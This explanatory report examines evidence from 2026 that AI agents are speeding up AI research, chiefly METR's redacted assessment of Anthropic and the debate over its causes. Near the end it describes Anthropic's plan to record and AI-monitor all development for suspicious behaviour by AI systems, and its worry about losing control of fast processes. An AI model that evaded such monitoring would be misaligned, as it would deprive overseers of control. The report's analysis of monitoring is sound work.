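In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude agents had carried out an AI safety project from hypothesis to result. The project studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

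The result is impressive, but the agents had perhaps ten times as many working hours as the two researchers. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had chosen the question and written the scoring rules, so the agents were still trying to improve a fixed metric, though they had a great deal of freedom in how to do it.

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research without giving them a score to work toward. The team includes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have criticized forecasts of an intelligence explosion, and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personalities language models adopt and one on detecting data that differs from what a model was trained on. Each agent ran on Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of AI use, and additional chips for experiments.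 The papers' original authors then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

Both papers failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the engineering without help, fixing broken chip environments and running hundreds of experiments. However, nine of the 11 collaborators who predicted in a survey how the agents would fail had expected them to get stuck on errors. Their early ideas also resembled the original authors' ideas, but the agents abandoned the ambitious ones after tests on data too small or artificial to be conclusive. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its method after five. The other concluded from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed, which Viet Nguyen, who graded its paper, called "a huge leap".

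AI reviewers had found many of the same faults, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex failed in nearly all the same ways.

Two projects are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and had already answered the same questions themselves in their own way. Still, the results contrast sharply with those from TasteVal, where Opus 4.8 matched the best experts' final scores. In these projects, it didn't come close to producing a publishable paper. The most obvious of many differences from TasteVal is that the agents had no score they could use to check whether an approach was working. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

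AI-written papers have passed ordinary peer review. One of three manuscripts from the AI Scientist-v2 system scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop, and a paper from another system, Zochi, was accepted at a main conference with human help on the manuscript. These successes are weaker evidence of research skill than they seem, because peer review is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, it found that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that get in.

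### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of building an AI assistant that could do an intern's research work by September 2026 and a stronger AI researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI judged this by its own metrics.

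OpenAI's definition is easy to meet because it covers well-defined tasks of up to a few days without specifying how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. In the six months before the announcement, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. In OpenAI's November results, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That is a reasonable standard for an intern, so OpenAI probably met its goal, but the goal was well below independent research.

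There are also signs that the agents are useful. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of OpenAI's main technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. Among researchers who run experiments, the average number per person reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI cautions that its compute had also grown, so the agents may not have caused the increase. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, and people still decided which ideas to pursue.

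### Who sets the direction

There is almost no direct evidence that AI can set a good research direction. TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, and people chose the question in Anthropic's project and in the two that failed. Testing this ability would take a long time, because it may take months or years to see whether a research direction was good. Anthropic acknowledges that large gaps remain in Claude's judgment about goals, and even the 26% of R&D work that it says Claude leads starts from a human instruction.

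Anthropic argues that AI progress could accelerate even with people choosing the direction, because ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues say that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development is open-ended research and how much is improvement towards well-defined goals.

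The NanoGPT results suggest a test that might settle that question. If agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, a company that uses them should see a burst of gains, then slower progress as those improvements run out. If Anthropic is right, agents should keep finding improvements in directions people have already chosen, even after the easy ones are gone.

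## METR's 2026 assessment of the pace of progress at Anthropic

To see whether a burst of gains at an AI company lasts, outsiders can follow the models it releases, but its researchers may already be using stronger ones. From August 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its records on both its released and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most direct evidence yet on the third step of the premise, that faster research labour speeds up AI progress. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

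### How METR carried out the assessment

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, contributing about as much labour as two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz quotes a longer list from METR, which includes measurements from pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

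METR didn't try out Anthropic's strongest internal models and had to rely on scores that Anthropic supplied. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked for access to these unreleased models nor received it. METR does more when it evaluates a model that is about to be released. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks and interviewed an employee, but it also had ten working days to run its own tests, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun.

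METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could decline individual requests and remove any non-public information from the published text. Midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

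METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. That gives it a reason to be lenient with Anthropic, but it isn't obvious which result Anthropic would have preferred. A fast pace appeals to investors but also brings the company closer to a threshold in its own safety policy. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration.

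### How AECI measures progress

METR's main public estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. No single benchmark can track progress for several years, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. The index gets around this by linking many benchmarks of different difficulty. In Epoch AI's original version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

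p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and *a* that best fit a large table of results. These values make it possible to compare two models that never took the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks they did take.

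Multiplying effective compute by a given factor always adds about the same number of points to the index, so a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in effective compute. If that relationship holds, doubling the number of points gained per year requires squaring the yearly growth factor of effective compute. For example, a company whose effective compute had been growing tenfold a year would need it to grow a hundredfold a year.

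The index is less reliable when models score close to 100%. In the formula, a rise from 97% to 98% implies about ten times as much extra ability as a rise from 50% to 51%. A few badly written questions, or a little luck, can therefore move a strong model's index noticeably. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so models score in this range on more of them.

The spacing of the scale also depends on assumptions about difficulty, because benchmark scores show which of two tests is harder more clearly than they show how much harder it is. An analyst who misjudges the gap between last year's hardest tests and this year's will misjudge the pace of recent progress in the same direction.

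### The estimates

METR compared AECI's rate of increase since October 2025 with its rate from March 2024 to October 2025. The table gives the newer rate as a multiple of the older one.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
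| METR's overall judgment | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

On the main estimate, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the old rate in one year. The interval, 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate, excludes anything close to 1, but Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions about difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. All of them show some acceleration, though at 1.1 it would be too small to matter much for the explosion argument.

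The estimate of 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case part of the later rise comes from correcting that understatement, and the acceleration is smaller than it looks. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would be a reason to give more weight to comparisons among Anthropic's own models.

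Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before October 2025, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look fast. Press coverage tended to omit details of this baseline. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, described the pace as about double that of a year earlier, but METR compared it with an average over 19 months.

METR's overall judgment of about 2 is close to the main AECI estimate, but METR also drew on non-public evidence. Most of the team supported the judgment, which applies only to well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. METR considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain, and Claude's two failed research papers are a reason to agree.

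### A lasting change or a single jump

A faster average pace over one year could mean that models now improve faster or that one unusually good model arrived, and only results from later models can distinguish the two. Suppose an index normally rises ten points a year, and a company trains a much larger model that adds another ten at once. The index gains 20 points that year, so the pace appears to have doubled. The next six months will bring five more points if the underlying rate hasn't changed, or ten if it has doubled.

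Several of those later Anthropic models were unreleased. Mowshowitz thinks that someone looking only at public models could have argued that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old rate. He thinks the internal models rule this out because they continue the faster rise. He also reports that adding the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. According to Brinsa, METR was more cautious and found only that the newer models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump.

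METR dated an unreleased model by the day it became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Dating released models by their launch and unreleased ones by their first internal use would make the newest models appear too early and the trend line too steep. The internal date is more relevant to the feedback argument, because a model can start helping with research as soon as staff can use it.

Some of these models may never be released. In August, Anthropic described an internal "Model 2" that seemed more powerful than its best released model and that it had no plans to release, according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anyone tracking only product launches would have missed it. But the best evidence for a lasting change comes from a handful of models that only Anthropic can test.

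### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. But it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster trend began. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

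The cause of the faster pace changed, but the pace stayed roughly the same. Perhaps the early boost would have faded if AI had not become the source of further gains. Anthropic had given a similar account in its August risk report. It was fairly confident that the 2025 speedup had other causes, but believed that its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. This is a claim about what would have happened without AI, so the trend alone can't confirm it. In the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) instead suspects that Anthropic got a boost from reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

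The multiplier implied by the 80% depends on how much the overall pace has increased. If the pace has doubled, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, AI alone makes progress 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use 1.7 as the basis for their new forecasts. The same calculation gives 1.2 if the overall pace is 1.3 times the old one, and 2.4 if it is three times.

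The interviews suggest how AI could have this effect. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to code, and that they now try far more ideas. The second step of the premise predicts this gain. But another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated their own speedup at about 12 times on average, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

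Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling to the gain in research labour that it would require. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted version. Her argument has three stages:

- Better algorithms are only one source of progress. If training compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. She widens this to between 2 and 3, because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.
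- Researchers also need compute for experiments. In a Cobb-Douglas function that gives labour and experiment compute equal weight, labour has to rise by the square of the gain in algorithms, which is 4 to 9 times.
- Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the gain has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months, she thinks the necessary figure may be around 10.

A tenfold gain is far above the roughly 1.6 to 3 that Kwa's method and the objections to it gave for researchers at Anthropic a few months earlier. If research labour had only tripled, the same Cobb-Douglas function implies that algorithms would improve 1.7 times as fast. Overall progress would then be between 1.4 and 1.5 times as fast, depending on whether algorithms supply half or two thirds of that progress. So either AI's help grew enormously between the spring and October, or labour matters more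 to progress than Cotra assumes, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks. Cotra cites the Slack polls as support, but they have all the weaknesses of earlier staff surveys, and METR gave them little weight.

### Bottlenecks and autonomous work

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz summarises the finding as no observed bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns. This is relevant to all three proposed limits, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, so readers can't tell whether METR looked at how much experiment compute researchers were waiting for, how well small experiments predicted large ones, or something else.

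Even if METR is right, a year ahead with no obvious bottleneck is compatible with a fairly low ceiling on research output. In a CES function with ρ at −0.4, the value that Epoch AI's researchers used to argue for an early bottleneck, ten times the labour on the same chips raises research output to 2.4 times its starting level. If algorithms supply two thirds of progress, the overall pace becomes 1.9 times the old one, which matches METR's main estimate. A company in this position would see no obvious bottleneck, but adding more labour could never raise its research output above 5.7 times the starting level. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, likewise thinks that the doubling rules out only the strictest views about compute.

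METR also reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully on its own, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. The acceleration so far has therefore come mostly from people working with AI. This supports the claim that progress can speed up well before automation is complete, a possibility that METR had accused Anthropic of overlooking in its February risk report. The assessment therefore contains no direct evidence about how research would go without people.

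### What Anthropic withheld

METR saw evidence it could not describe, including key intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. It was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose where they depended on redacted material. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

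Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that McCandlish also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is plausible, because a company that learned which training changes had worked, or which expected obstacle turned out not to matter, could skip months of experiments. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding nearly everything that would let outsiders judge how close it is to an intelligence explosion.

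Readers can see the AECI estimates, how much they vary and some of what employees said. They have to trust METR on the 80% attribution, the absence of bottlenecks and the judgment that the hidden evidence supports a doubling. They also have to trust Anthropic on the benchmark scores of its unreleased models. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

The redacted evidence may be weaker than Mowshowitz thinks. He infers that METR was allowed to publish only part of its case and that the full case is stronger. But METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to combine it. The redacted material evidently persuaded most of the team, but it didn't settle how large the acceleration is, since METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is no narrower than the AECI interval.

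### Anthropic's threshold for acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public plan for handling dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for automated research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company can reach it in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years at the baseline pace. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity, which would be much easier.

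For the second route, the company also compares its pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration. Because of this last condition, the threshold tests the feedback step as well as the third step.

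Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, described how the policy's threshold had changed since the previous report. In the public text, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic also said it was less confident than before that it remained below the threshold.

METR had also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. A reader told "less than 2" might imagine 1.3, and METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

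In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on the February report, accepting its conclusion because of evidence that had appeared after its publication.

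Anthropic's position changed quickly that autumn, as Zinner's comparison of its stock-market filings shows. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it wrote that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

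The last two statements are compatible, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns where Anthropic's research is heading. Deciding based on expectations also makes practical sense, because a faster trend in benchmark scores shows up only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waits for clear proof will act late. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen some of the forecasts but could not publish them.

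Whether Anthropic had already met the threshold on observed progress depends largely on the baseline. Cotra read the assessment alongside the policy and concluded on 6 November that it had. But METR compared the recent pace with an average, while the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress achieved without much help from AI. If Anthropic had once sustained 1.2 times METR's average pace without such help, the index would have to rise at 2.4 times that average to count as a doubling. And if factors other than AI contributed heavily to the speedup of late 2025, as both METR and Anthropic think likely, some of that faster pace might belong in the baseline. METR's estimate of 1.9 could then fall well short of the threshold.

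Under its policy, Anthropic plans to respond by recording all critical AI-development activity, an arrangement it calls "eyes on everything", and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans more ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models are aligned, and further risk reports with outside review. In the November filing, Anthropic said only that it was still evaluating the implications of having met the threshold. It also warned that, as Claude speeds up the company's work, the company might lose sight of processes that people could then find hard to understand and control.

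## Competing explanations of the faster pace

METR credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for that figure, so outsiders have had to debate the cause using public facts. The index of Anthropic's models began to rise faster in late 2025, when METR thinks factors other than AI contributed substantially. Training compute didn't grow faster than before. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have strong coding agents, so if agents explain the change at Anthropic, a similar change should be visible at those companies.

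dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* that METR's assessment quotes an Anthropic researcher whose "favored interpretation" of the faster pace is a factor other than AI. Anthropic redacted the factor.

### Faster researchers

Cotra's estimate that a doubling takes 4 to 9 times the research labour, and by now perhaps 10, rests on several assumptions. One is how much of progress comes from better algorithms. Let s be that share in normal times, and a the factor by which algorithms now improve faster. If training compute grows as usual, the overall pace is

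s × a + (1 − s)

For this to equal 2, a must be (1 + s)/s, which is 2.5 if algorithms supply two thirds of progress and 3 if they supply half. On a logarithmic scale, METR's 80% means that AI alone makes progress 1.74 times as fast, which lowers a to between 2.1 and 2.5.

Cotra takes a to be between 2 and 3 and squares it, because she gives labour and experiment compute equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas function. Other exponents on labour give very different answers:

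| Exponent on labour | Labour needed if algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast | Labour needed if they improve 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 times | 4.8 times |
| 0.55 | 5.3 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.5 | 6.3 times | 9 times |
| 0.3 | 21 times | 39 times |

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research prefers 0.55 but finds the values at both ends somewhat plausible. If labour is a poorer substitute for chips than Cobb-Douglas assumes, the labour requirement rises further. With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, a CES function gives a requirement of 11 times for the middle column and 22 times for the last. With ρ = −1, no amount of labour would be enough.

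Cotra's last step raises the estimate from a range of 4 to 9 to about 10, to account for easy ideas running out sooner. That adjustment could need to be much larger. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year and this takes a tripling of research inputs, as Cunningham and colleagues estimated, then sustaining 2.5 times that pace for just six months would require multiplying the initial 6.3-fold increase in labour by about five, to over 30-fold. Nobody at Anthropic is known to have reported an average gain that large. Either ideas become harder to find more slowly than this estimate implies, or something besides AI labour contributed to the faster pace.

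Cotra's tenfold gain means that researchers would do everything ten times faster, including reading and thinking. That would achieve much more than having ten times the staff. In July, Kwa (2026) inferred an uplift of more than 2 from the volume of code at Anthropic.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, tests such figures by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. He had earlier used a sevenfold speedup in an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings. He worked out that, if that figure were true, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than its frontier models. He doubts its researchers would agree.

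OpenAI had asked its own staff a similar question. The researchers estimated that the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Using Greenblatt's formula, Tadepalli calculates that either trade implies researchers work about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%. But the question leaves out any speedup from GPT-5.2 itself, which dates from December 2025. It also concerns a different company, and people may be reluctant to say they would trade away their colleagues. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher.

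OpenAI's records of its agents' work are also hard to reconcile with a large uplift. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) reports that researchers' use of coding tools rose by about 900% from July to November and that code per contributor also rose steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. It argues that OpenAI's models are close enough to Anthropic's that a doubling caused by AI should have appeared at both companies. The experiment count is only a rough test, since researchers might be running larger or better-chosen experiments. A chip shortage would also produce a flat count. That would suggest that AI labour alone was not enough to speed up work at OpenAI, but it would not show that Anthropic had the same shortage.

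### Late reinforcement learning

AI progress had already sped up once, before coding agents could have been responsible. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose 90% faster from April 2024 than before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and with much heavier use of reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever worked.

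nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration was really OpenAI's. The slope of OpenAI's scores roughly doubled and its models took over the frontier, while Anthropic's scores showed no such change. Anthropic's slope then roughly doubled in late 2025, which shows up in Epoch AI's public index as well as in Anthropic's own. In both cases the scores follow a fairly straight line before the break and another after it. Nobody thought coding agents had caused OpenAI's break, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. If each company sped up once by a similar factor, perhaps Anthropic simply scaled up reinforcement learning later.

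This would also explain why the industry as a whole isn't moving at four times its early pace. As a rough check, Epoch AI's best score for an individual model rose by 26.6 points from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, or about 15 a year. It rose by another 9.4 points from Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 17 a year. Most of these scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, so released models show little sign of a second acceleration by June.

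The type of progress also fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight kinds of curve fit four measures of ability. On three measures, the best fit used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and the reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. These three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. However, WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a modest acceleration.

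There are several objections to nostalgebraist's explanation. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so it can't have started late because it lacked the method. The explanation works only if Anthropic didn't use reinforcement learning at large scale until months later. METR could also check the explanation, because the data it saw included measurements from reinforcement learning and the training compute used in each area, according to Mowshowitz. It still credited AI with most of the current acceleration, though readers can't see its reasons.

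METR's estimate for all developers together compares the period since October 2025 with one that began in March 2024, so the earlier period already contains OpenAI's break. If the industry had sped up only once, the estimate should be close to 1, but METR got 1.4. That figure includes Anthropic's own late break, so it isn't clear how much of the increase is new for the industry.

Another reply is that the boost can last only so long, because a company that starts with little reinforcement learning can multiply it many times over only until it takes up much of the training budget. dprkay suspects that reinforcement learning's share is already very high and may be impossible to double again. If Anthropic's early gains came from that catch-up, something else must be sustaining the pace now, and AI labour is an obvious candidate. But OpenAI's scores kept rising at their faster rate long after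 2024, and agents were weak for much of that time, so a boost of this kind doesn't have to fade within a year.

### More compute for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but, as Tadepalli notes, not in experiment compute. Cotra's calculation and Tadepalli's own earlier one both assume that experiment compute stayed on its usual trend. In Greenblatt's formula, having twice as much experiment compute as the trend implies makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no help from AI. It also reduces the labour needed to double the pace, from 5.3 times to 3.0 times. The lower figure is at the top of the range that Kwa's method and its critics gave for Anthropic.

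Tadepalli's main evidence is an argument about incentives. If agents let researchers prepare three times as many experiments, the chips to run them become more valuable, and a sensible company provides more. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he assumes that Anthropic raised experiment compute in the same proportion as AI raised research labour. The exponents, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, then determine each input's share of the gain, so AI would account for 44 percentage points of METR's 80% and the extra chips for 36.

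Staff comments in METR's assessment are consistent with this. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that one researcher described being limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by code. It also reports METR's finding that experiment compute would not be a significant bottleneck over the next year, which Tadepalli attributes to Anthropic's ability to provide more compute.

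The argument is weaker if chips become more expensive as a company uses more of them. Anthropic has to buy extra chips in a tight market or take them from training and paying customers. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that chip rental prices, which usually fall by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. But costs would have to rise steeply to support METR's figure. By Tadepalli's calculation, AI's share of the joint gain reaches 80% only if the cost of each additional chip rises about 2.5-fold every time the company doubles its experiment compute.

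Tadepalli has no measurement of Anthropic's experiment compute, so this analysis shows only what a well-run company would have done. If Anthropic bought extra chips because its agents had made them more useful, then AI accounts for both the faster labour and the extra chips. METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% could then both be right, depending on whether AI's share includes the effect of those chips. The smaller figure is the one that matters for a software intelligence explosion, which has to happen on a fixed stock of hardware.

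Tadepalli also uses Google DeepMind as evidence. In the spring, its best public model was far behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but by November its new Gemini models had largely caught up. Its published results on automating research looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. Tadepalli concludes that having the best internal agents isn't yet decisive. But nobody outside the company knows how good DeepMind's internal models were, and Google has so many chips that its recovery could equally support his point about compute.

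### The dispute over Mythos

People began arguing in the spring about a jump in progress, long before METR's assessment. Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, and represented about six months of progress at the old rate on Anthropic's index. Todd considered four explanations. First, the score might be a fluke or reflect Anthropic catching up after a slow period. Second, Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of training compute, which would bring future progress forward without raising the later rate. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times as large. Third, Anthropic's models might have learned general skills that help with tasks of any length. Fourth, AI might have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

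Todd thought the first two were the most plausible. He guessed that AI had sped up overall progress by only about 1.2 times, too little to explain such a jump. An outside analyst also converted Mythos's score to Epoch AI's scale and found it about on the industry's trend. A commenter pointed out that both charts used Anthropic's scores and differed in which models they included, correcting Todd's suspicion that Anthropic's index gave more weight to coding. Mythos was therefore ahead of Anthropic's own past trend but roughly on the industry's, which fits the idea that Anthropic was catching up.

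Todd proposed checking whether the next one or two major models were also above the old trend. They were, and the unreleased models in METR's assessment continued the rise. This rules out a jump followed by a return to the old rate, but a smaller jump could still account for part of the faster pace. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a step up at Mythos and found that a slope 1.63 times the old one then fits the data quite well. For AI to explain a 1.63-fold increase in pace, Greenblatt's formula requires 3.4 times the labour, compared with 5.3 times for a doubling.

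This version also has problems. If Anthropic's training compute stayed on trend, a Mythos-sized jump in compute is hard to explain, unless Mythos was on trend and the smaller Opus models of that spring were below it. dprkay also finds that the newest Opus models are improving faster than the Mythos line, at about 35 points a year compared with 27 to 29. Those rates can't both last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. The Opus models might be improving faster because Anthropic is using Mythos to train them, in which case their faster pace would be another temporary catch-up.

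A similar dispute arose over OpenAI in November. METR had analysed a sudden improvement in how well the company's models predict text, and gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objected that the analysis left out an ordinary explanation. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and then used chips it already had for larger runs. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

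### Hiring and benchmarks

Some staff attribute the faster pace to hiring. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. But hiring alone can't plausibly explain a doubling. Tadepalli's 98% figure implies that a company needs about four times the staff to match the effect of everyone working twice as fast. On that basis, having twice as many research staff as the usual trend would predict would make overall progress only about 1.14 times as fast. Anthropic was also hiring during the earlier period, so only growth beyond that rate could help explain the change. A few exceptional hires could matter more than their number suggests.

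Benchmark tuning could distort the estimate in either direction, as METR's two explanations for its figure of 1.4 show. dprkay raises the subtler concern that people write new benchmarks in response to what models can do, while companies train models in response to benchmarks. An index built from such tests might tend towards straight lines regardless of the models' real progress.

### Combined causes and how to separate them

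Most of these explanations are compatible. Late reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration and AI labour could have sustained it, which is close to METR's account. More experiment compute and faster labour reinforce each other. A jump at Mythos could have come on top of a real change in slope. Only the strongest versions conflict. For example, AI labour and late reinforcement learning cannot both have caused nearly all of the current acceleration.

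The faster pace could also be explained without a tenfold gain in labour if several causes each contributed modestly. Suppose Mythos was partly a one-off jump, so that the lasting pace is 1.63 times the old one, and that experiment compute is 1.5 times its usual trend. Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers would then need to work 2.4 times as fast, close to Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5. The 1.5 is only an illustration, and the calculation ignores ideas getting harder to find, but it shows how much Cotra's conclusion depends on what else changed at Anthropic.

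| Data | Result that would favour AI labour | Result that would favour another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment compute by month since early 2025 | It stayed on trend | It rose well above trend (more compute) |
| Reinforcement-learning compute used for each model | It grew steadily through 2025 and 2026 | It surged in late 2025 (late reinforcement learning) |
| Training runs of equal size using methods from different months | Gains came faster as agents improved | Gains stayed steady while models grew (larger models) |
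| Scores of internal models at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | They also sped up after late 2025 | Only Anthropic's did (catching up) |
| New benchmarks written after the models were finished | The acceleration is about as large | It shrinks (benchmark tuning) |

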